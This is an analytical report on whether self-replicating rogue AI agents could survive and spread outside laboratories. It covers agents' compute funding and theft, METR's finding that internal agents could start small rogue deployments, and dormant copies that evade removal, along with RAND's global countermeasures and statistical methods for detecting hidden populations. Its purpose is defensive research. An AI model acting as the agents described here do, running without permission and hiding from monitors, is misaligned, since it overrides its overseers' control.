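A population of agents needs GPUs for as long as it exists, and has to steal or pay for them. A botnet of cameras, by comparison, costs its operator very little to run, because each camera needs only a small program and the cameras' owners pay for the electricity.

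Renting an A100 GPU costs $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. If it serves ten copies, as each GPU did at the end of the Toronto runs, each copy has to earn only $2.40–4.80 a day to cover the rent. The harder part is earning and spending money without a legal identity. Banks open accounts only for people and registered organisations. Large cloud companies check who their customers are, and the models in AISI's RepliBench tests struggled to pass these checks. Some smaller providers accept cryptocurrency directly from software agents, but one of them advertises only hundreds of H100 GPUs, which would not support a very large population.

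Some evidence suggests that an AI system can attract money. Truth Terminal, a language model with a following on social media, received $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen. It became a millionaire on paper after promoting a cryptocurrency that an anonymous admirer had created. People gave it money partly because it was a novelty and an art project, so the hundredth such agent would probably earn much less. North Korean operatives have obtained remote jobs at more than 320 companies and used AI tools for most of the work, but they still needed people in the United States to look after the laptops that made them appear to be working there. Neither example shows that an agent could support itself without human help.

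Earning money also takes time away from spreading. If a copy spends half its time on paid work, it makes a new copy every 20 days instead of every ten. With an average life of 14 days, its reproduction number falls from 1.4 to 0.7, so copies would have to last more than 20 days on average for the population to grow. Copies on rented machines might well last that long, because no owner is looking for an intruder. But each payment leaves a record, and the supplier can close the account.

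An agent that steals computing power does not need income to pay for it, and criminals already use AI models at someone else's expense through hijacked accounts. But a cloud company may notice a jump in use and revoke the account, which would remove every copy that depends on it. Agents that rely on theft would therefore be removed more often than agents that pay, and would have to keep finding new victims just to maintain their numbers.

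Agents that AI companies run internally do not need to find their own hardware, because the company supplies it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

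A rogue deployment inside a company is a narrower danger than the one in METR's 2024 threat model. It has to go unnoticed by one well-equipped operator, and it ends if that operator finds it and switches it off. The assessment is therefore weak evidence about whether agents could survive on stolen or rented machines elsewhere. Outsiders also cannot fully check it, because the companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and withhold non-public details.

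### How hard an established population would be to remove

The policy researchers who described highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) think early versions may fail without doing significant damage, because they might not get enough money or computing power to cover their own costs.

The researchers are much more pessimistic about removing a population that has already spread across many countries. Defenders would have to distinguish the agents' activity from legitimate AI work, trace it to particular machines and act before the agents moved. That would require cooperation between cloud companies, police forces and governments with competing interests, and any copies they missed could rebuild the population. The agents might also leave dormant copies, which produce no traffic or GPU load until they start up. The researchers point out that large botnets stay active for years despite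 police action, and that online black markets reappear within months of a shutdown.

Those comparisons are better evidence that removal is slow than that it is nearly impossible. Botnets and black markets survive partly because people who profit from them repair them, as Emotet's return shows. Agents would have to make those repairs themselves, on scarcer hardware whose owners have more to lose than the owner of a hijacked camera.

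The same researchers describe a middle outcome, where constant pressure from the authorities keeps the number of agents stable, much as policing limits cybercrime without ending it. The agents would overrun poorly protected machines but not spread much beyond them. This resembles the population of about 660 in the earlier example, which grows until it runs short of free hosts, then levels off. Even this outcome may be unlikely if agents can find very little computing power or if other agents compete for the same machines.

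All these outcomes are possible in the growth model. An agent that struggles to cover its expenses makes few copies and dies out. If an agent spreads faster than defenders remove it, it grows until something else limits it. The disagreement is about the values of b and d, and nobody has measured either for self-replicating agents outside a laboratory.

The researchers also consider what could upset a stable balance. Training a new model takes resources on the scale of a leading AI company, which escaped agents are unlikely to have. But if someone invented a way for models to keep learning that took few resources, the agents might improve faster than defenders could respond. Agents might also pay corrupt officials or militias in a weak state to protect their machines. The researchers call this highly speculative, since an agent would need to negotiate exceptionally well and governments would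 be very wary of dealing with it.

### Measures against a global population

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider measures that affect the whole world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer (2025) of the American policy research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI so dangerous that severe collateral damage might be acceptable.

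The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and those that house large computing facilities may weaken it even more. The attack might therefore cripple the power grid but spare many of the machines that run the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

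Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would still disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. The internet also has few central points where anyone could switch it off. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. If all these servers stopped, stored copies of the records would keep many addresses working for about a day, and an AI could still use the numbers directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

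A shutdown would stop the agents from spreading or coordinating, but it would not remove them. In the growth model, it would lower b without raising d. Defenders would then have to find and clean the infected machines without using the internet. An agent that hosts its own model could keep running through the shutdown and resume spreading when connections returned.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power, and another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. He considers these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A hunting tool might need so much independence to win that its makers could lose control of it too. Its substantial advantage would be that its operators could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for hardware.

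Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on coordinating their plans before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants also stressed the need to have capabilities and plans in place beforehand.

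Vermeer excludes local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, and options that need lengthy negotiation between countries. His pessimism therefore applies to emergency action by one country against an extraordinarily capable opponent. Against a few hundred copies of a weaker agent, defenders could use the ordinary methods that at least partly worked against botnets. They could publish signs of infection, ask cloud companies to suspend accounts and help owners fix their machines, without having to damage the networks they were trying to protect.

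### What a catastrophe would take

The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the harm they can do. Frontline's *Cyber War!* reports that Slammer infected just over 75,000 machines and disrupted banks, cash machines and an election in Canada, although the worm did nothing except spread. The botnets that authorities acted against in March 2026 included about 40 times as many devices and caused no comparable breakdown. Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with traffic, which a slow and quiet agent would not do.

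Access to the right systems can matter more than numbers. In 2017, the Russian attack NotPetya entered companies through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Causing the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei warned about would take at least 20 attacks of that size, or one that reached more important systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change the reasons for this, some more than others.

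A contained population could still attack many targets. If 660 copies with one GPU each worked at the pace of the Toronto worm, they would make about 22,000 attempts a week. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, they would break into about 220 machines a week, even without the population growing. Most of these would probably be poorly protected machines that mattered only to their owners. That would be a costly, long-lasting crime problem, but success against such machines would not be enough to disable a power grid or a major software supplier.

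The agents best able to persist are probably the least able to cause that kind of harm, because the easiest models to host are weaker. This trade-off may not last, because surviving agents could switch to a better model of the same size when someone released one. Persistence would then give the agents time to become dangerous, though defenders could use that time to find them and repair the machines they relied on.

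Some disasters might require only a single intrusion. The policy researchers who developed the HACCA concept worry about an agent entering a military system connected to the control of nuclear weapons during an international crisis. A government might blame a rival state, believe an attack was about to begin, and have only minutes to decide how to respond. Senior US commanders have described the cyber threat to their current nuclear control systems as fairly minimal, because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation could add connections. In this scenario, the number of copies matters mainly because more copies, spreading for longer, have more chances to enter such a system.

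Human extinction would require much more than persistence. Vermeer suggests that an AI posing such a threat might need extensive control over digital and physical systems, the ability to survive without people to maintain it, and goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. A population of agents on hijacked servers would lack at least the ability to survive without people, who still supply the electricity and replace broken hardware. Disabling the power grid would also shut down many of the agents' own hosts.

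## What evidence would settle the question of undetected operation

The incidents of 2026 are consistent with either no self-replicating agents or a well-hidden population of them. The lack of sightings is more reassuring the more likely defenders were to find such a population if it existed.

### How much silence shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a population exists. Let c be the chance that defenders would have found it by now if it did. If they have found nothing, the probability becomes

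p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Someone might initially think there is a 20% chance that a population of self-replicating agents is operating. If they think defenders had a 90% chance of finding such a population, and defenders have found none, their estimate should drop to about 2%. If they think defenders had only a 10% chance, it should drop to about 18%.

c also depends on the kind of agent. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a noisy population, 10% to a quiet one and 80% to none at all. If defenders would find a noisy population 90% of the time and a quiet one 10% of the time, finding nothing cuts the probability of a noisy population to about 1% and leaves the probability of a quiet one at 10%. Finding nothing can therefore be strong evidence against the agents that critics describe, which make huge transfers and scan constantly, but almost no evidence against agents that leave fewer traces.

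Silence is also better evidence against large populations than small ones. In the earlier honeypot example, a copy that tried 50 machines had about a 5% chance of reaching a decoy. If the decoy's operators recognised one agent in ten, each copy would have about a 0.5% chance of giving the population away. Ten copies would do so about 5% of the time, 100 copies 39% of the time and 1,000 copies more than 99% of the time. (This assumes that the copies run independent risks. If they all avoid decoys in the same way, a thousand copies may be as hard to find as one.)

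A longer period without detections is better evidence that no agents are operating only if someone is monitoring the networks where they could run. If no sensor covers home networks, c is close to zero for a population of agents on those networks, and ten years without a detection would be little more informative than one.

### Tests with a known number of intruders

To estimate c, researchers need cases where they already know how many agents are present. In a seeded test, they release a known number of harmless stand-ins into a contained network and count how many the defenders find. A stand-in might produce the file transfers, GPU load or logins of a real copy but be unable to spread. The network would need a working security team that doesn't know when the test begins, and enough ordinary activity to produce the usual false alarms. Otherwise, defenders would do better in the test than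 in their normal jobs.

Even if defenders found every stand-in, the true escape rate could be above zero. If a share e of stand-ins escapes detection on average, defenders find all n of them with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an escape rate of 5%, they would still find all 60 stand-ins about 4.6% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, finding all 60 cannot exclude an escape rate of just under 5%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when there are n successes and no failures. In a population of 1,000 copies, a 5% escape rate means defenders would miss about 50. If they found 58 of the 60 stand-ins, the upper limit would be about 10%.

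A 5% escape rate could be enough for the population to grow. In the earlier example, each copy made a new one every ten days but was removed after seven, so the population shrank. If 5% of copies escaped and lasted 200 days, the average copy would leave about 1.7 successors. Keeping that average below one would require an escape rate below about 1.6%, and showing this would take a test with nearly 200 stand-ins in which every one was detected.

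The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Sixty identical stand-ins on one network would tend to give similar results, as repeated attempts by one model at one task do. Sixty stand-ins of different kinds, spread over 20 organisations, would be much better evidence. Even this design would probably overstate how good the average organisation's defences are, because organisations that volunteer are likely to have better security than those that don't.

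The Toronto experiment may provide a starting point, though researchers would still have to add a security team. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test environment publicly so that others can evaluate defences in it. They are also working with the university on a process for vetted researchers to request the worm's code.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Seeded tests measure how well defenders find stand-ins. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates how many real cases defenders have missed. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If many animals in the second sample have tags, the population is probably small. Software engineers have used the same reasoning to estimate the number of faults in a large program.

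Suppose one sensor network finds 40 hosts infected by an agent, another finds 30, and 12 hosts appear on both lists. The second network found 12 of the first network's 40 hosts, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all infected hosts, its own 30 hosts imply a total of 100:

N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the networks found 58 different hosts (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unseen. With only 12 matches, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 75 to 145 hosts.

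The calculation requires that each host's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it appears on the other, a condition that *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) states. Infected hosts would probably fail to meet it. Suppose there are 200 infected hosts, and half of them are in homes where neither network has sensors. The networks could still find 40 and 30 hosts with 12 in common, all from the other half. The estimate would still be 100, but 142 hosts would be unseen instead of 42. The estimate is too low when both networks miss copies for the same reason, as they would with agents that hide well.

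Research on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic, shows how large the error might be. In one common type, the attacker sends requests to other people's servers in the victim's name, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers set up honeypots that pose as such servers. One honeypot project used capture–recapture to estimate that it saw between 85.1% and 96.6% of these attacks.

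*SoK: A Data-driven View* (Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues, 2023) checked that kind of claim against three months of attacks recorded by a leading company that protects customers from them. Large honeypot platforms had seen at most 11% of those attacks. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the error of capture–recapture alone. But the paper found that the honeypots missed attacks mainly because many attackers never contacted them, so more sensitive detection would not have helped. Capture–recapture fails for the same reason.

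Adding sensors also gave the honeypot researchers false confidence. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) reports that five sensors on the same platform saw 99.5% of the victims and 50 sensors saw 99.9%. The extra sensors were only finding the same kind of attack, so the small increase did not mean that almost nothing was left to find. The paper goes on to show that the platform did not see everything.

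Other comparisons found similarly little overlap. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) compared attacks recorded at an internet exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another, with those recorded by a worldwide honeypot network run by the security company CrowdStrike. The honeypots recorded 8.18% of the exchange point's attacks, and less than 1% of the honeypots' targets appeared in the exchange point's data.

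Capture–recapture can also give estimates that are too high if the two networks detect different things. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared honeypots with network telescopes, which record traffic sent to unused internet addresses. The telescopes saw about 32% of all known targets and the honeypots about 69%, with under 2% seen by both. Telescopes and honeypots mostly detect different types of attack, so we would expect a small overlap even if each had found nearly everything of its own type. The formula would still put the true number of targets at about 14 times the number known.

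For self-replicating agents, two lists from similar sensors would therefore tend to give too low an estimate of the number of agents, while two lists from very different sensors could give an estimate that is too high. Seeded tests could help correct both errors. If researchers placed the same stand-ins for agents within reach of both sensor networks, they would know how many of them both networks had missed.

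### How far counts of botnets differed

Counting infected machines is difficult even when researchers control a botnet. In 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara took over Torpig, a botnet that stole passwords and bank details, for ten days by registering a web address that infected computers were going to contact. The Register (2009) reports that they counted about 180,000 infected computers, which had connected from 1.2 million internet (IP) addresses, so counting addresses would have overestimated the botnet's size almost sevenfold.

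The researchers could tell the difference because each infected computer sent an identifier derived from its hard disk, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara (2013). Most botnets don't provide such an identifier. Internet providers regularly give their customers new IP addresses, so one computer can appear many times in a count over a long period. Böck, Levin and colleagues report in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* that the error for Torpig was only 36.5% in a single-day count.

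Counting addresses can also give too low a number, because the computers in a home or office often share one address and several infections can look like one. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) concludes that daily address counts are useful for comparing networks but cannot show how many machines are infected. Böck and colleagues reduce overcounting by estimating how long each internet company's customers keep an address. They estimate that, over 28 days, their method was 51.6% more accurate than the best earlier one for the botnet Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai.

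Address changes would also distort capture–recapture estimates. If they hid six of the 12 matches in the earlier example, the estimate would double from 100 hosts to 200.

Different definitions of size can produce even larger gaps between estimates. One botnet appeared to contain 48,500 machines over the tracking period, but never more than 3,000 at once. The smaller number matters more for persistence because it measures how many copies are running at the same time.

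An industry group estimated 4.6 million Conficker infections by watching the web addresses that infected machines contacted. IBM had published a quite different estimate, and Holly Stewart of IBM's security division said nobody had a perfect answer, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*. A new variant had also begun to pass instructions directly between infected machines, so the group's method could not easily count its infections.

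Agents that each host their own model would be harder to count than Torpig, because there might be no control server to take over. Researchers have counted botnets without central servers by following contacts from one infected machine to the next, or by adding machines of their own to the network. Both methods could work on agents that cooperate, as the Toronto copies did, but neither would find copies that never contact one another.

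### Which measurements would decide the matter

A count of agents would show whether a population exists now. To judge whether one could survive, researchers would have to measure together how often agents succeed in copying themselves and how long each copy lasts before defenders remove it. If a copy tries to replicate once a day and lasts 14 days, it needs a success rate of about 7% to replace itself. If defenders remove it after three days, it needs about 33%. A success rate of 15% would therefore support the fragility objection on a network where copies last three days, but undermine it on one where they last 14.

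| Measurement | Result that would strengthen an objection | Result that would weaken it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt against active defenders | Fragility: the rate falls to 1–2% once a security team responds | The rate stays near the Toronto worm's 34% | Tests without human defenders; Zero Energy had only automated protection |
| Time to detection | Detectability: defenders find nearly all copies within days, including on neglected machines | A few per cent of copies last for months | Mandiant's median of 14 days for human intruders; about two and a half days at Hugging Face |
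| Time from detection to removal | Detectability: owners remove copies within a day and fix the weakness | Owners ignore warnings, or the same machines host copies again | Under an hour at AISI, on its own machines; years for many Conficker infections |
| Share of suitable GPU hosts that someone monitors | Detectability: nearly all, including small companies and homes | A large share has no monitoring | Scans that count exposed servers but not who watches them |
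| Weeks of unattended operation | Fragility: copies stall, or each generation leaves fewer successors | A population replaces its losses for months despite defenders | Seven days in Toronto, without defenders |

The most direct test of the fragility objection would be to run the same agent on the same network with and without a security team, and compare how often its attempts succeed and how often they lead to the loss of a copy. Testing several teams would show how much the results depend on the defenders' skill. The results would matter most for local spread and less for household devices, since few of their owners have a security team.

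A seeded test can include the copies that nobody finds when it measures time to detection, while records of real incidents leave them out. If defenders found 45 of 60 stand-ins after an average of four days, and the other 15 were still running when the test ended after 30 days, the average time to detection for all 60 would be at least 10.5 days.

The removal rate is the easiest of these quantities to study without an agent, because owners face a similar task with ordinary malware. Researchers have used Conficker's attempts to contact its control addresses to estimate how quickly different countries cleaned up infected computers. Cleanup seemed to take longer than replacing computers that ran the outdated Windows XP, and national anti-botnet centres had no visible effect on it. These rates probably predict the removal of dependent copies better than the removal of copies that host a model,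 which owners have more reason to remove.

It would be fairly easy to estimate what share of GPU hosts are monitored. An organisation could run a harmless calculation on a random sample of its GPUs without telling the people who look after them, then count how many ask about it. Machines such as gaming computers and forgotten servers matter most to the argument but are the hardest to include, because their owners are unlikely to take part in a study. If even volunteers overlooked a third of the calculations, the detectability objection would be much weaker.

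Long unattended runs would test both objections at once, since a population that lasts has to keep working and avoid removal. Seven days is too short, because a population that halves every 16 days, as in the earlier model, would still have nearly three quarters of its copies. After 12 weeks it would have less than 3%, and growth in a population would be as easy to recognise as this decline.

### Proposals for gathering the evidence

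Mittelsteadt and colleagues made several proposals in May 2026 that would supply some of these measurements. They note that policymakers have almost no empirical evidence of how much autonomous hacking is happening.

Their quickest proposal is for organisations that already run honeypots to start recording signs of AI agents. Amazon, for example, operates tens of thousands of sensors that imitate cloud machines. Even a rough estimate of how common agents are would improve on the current evidence, which comes from a handful of research projects. Another of their proposals is to set decoys of graded difficulty, which would show over time what real attackers' agents can do. AI companies could also place decoy files that look like model weights inside their own networks, so that any agent that touched one would set off an alarm.

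A simple honeypot costs a few thousand dollars, but a large and realistic deployment can cost tens of millions. Companies sell about $2.7 billion of decoy technology a year, though few of their customers yet see AI agents as a near-term threat. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want governments to fund research and act as early customers. They also warn that attackers can feed decoys false information, as attackers once did to get legitimate security companies' web addresses onto block lists.

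The report's second proposal is a common standard for public alerts about attacks by agents. Companies describe such attacks inconsistently and often leave out which version of a model the attacker used. Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign because it didn't explain how the company measured its figure of 80–90% automation, or say whether the figure counted the human work of building the attack system. Under the proposed standard, alerts would name the model and harness, state how much of the attack was automated and concentrate on behaviour that is hard to change. They would give less weight to addresses and file names, which an agent can replace quickly.

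Capture–recapture requires that two organisations have seen the same population, and consistent alerts would make this easier to check. But attackers can read public alerts too, and an agent could adapt to them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that would share information and coordinate responses to attacks. They model it on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. About 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them, which suggests that each member sees only part of the fraudulent activity.

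In May 2026, the alert standard and the exchange were only proposals. Governments and companies were still being asked to draw up plans for the exchange, and the proposals left open who should pay for it and whether the industry would adopt a standard. Some AI companies already published reports on misuse, but on their own schedules.

An exchange might have linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents sooner, but only if OpenAI had recognised its records as relevant and shared them. It would help less with an agent running an open-weight model on stolen machines, because no company would have such records.

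### What such tests cannot settle

Hunting for the Toronto worm could settle the question in only one direction, because the worm makes no attempt to hide. If a good security team failed to find it, that would seriously weaken the detectability objection, since a worm that hides should be even harder to find. If the team found it at once, that would be little evidence about whether a worm that does hide would be detected.

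Including concealment would make the test more informative but also more dangerous. The software might escape or leak, and the published results could teach attackers what works. One compromise is to study hiding and spreading separately. Human experts could try to hide stand-in programs that cannot copy themselves, then publish the share that defenders found without explaining how the rest stayed hidden. This would show how well defenders cope with a skilled opponent, but not whether an agent could hide as well as the experts while also spreading.

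Any result would also soon be out of date. If researchers took nine months to prepare, run and publish a test, the leading models would by then be able to complete tasks about four times as long as the tested model could, at the pace METR estimated in January. Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at concealment, and defenders' tools would have changed too, so it would be hard to know whether the old result overstated or understated agents' current ability to avoid detection.

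Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the test network and repeating the test with each new generation of models and defences. If defenders found 95% of stand-ins one year and 80% the next, the decline would be a warning even if no one had yet found an agent spreading outside a laboratory.
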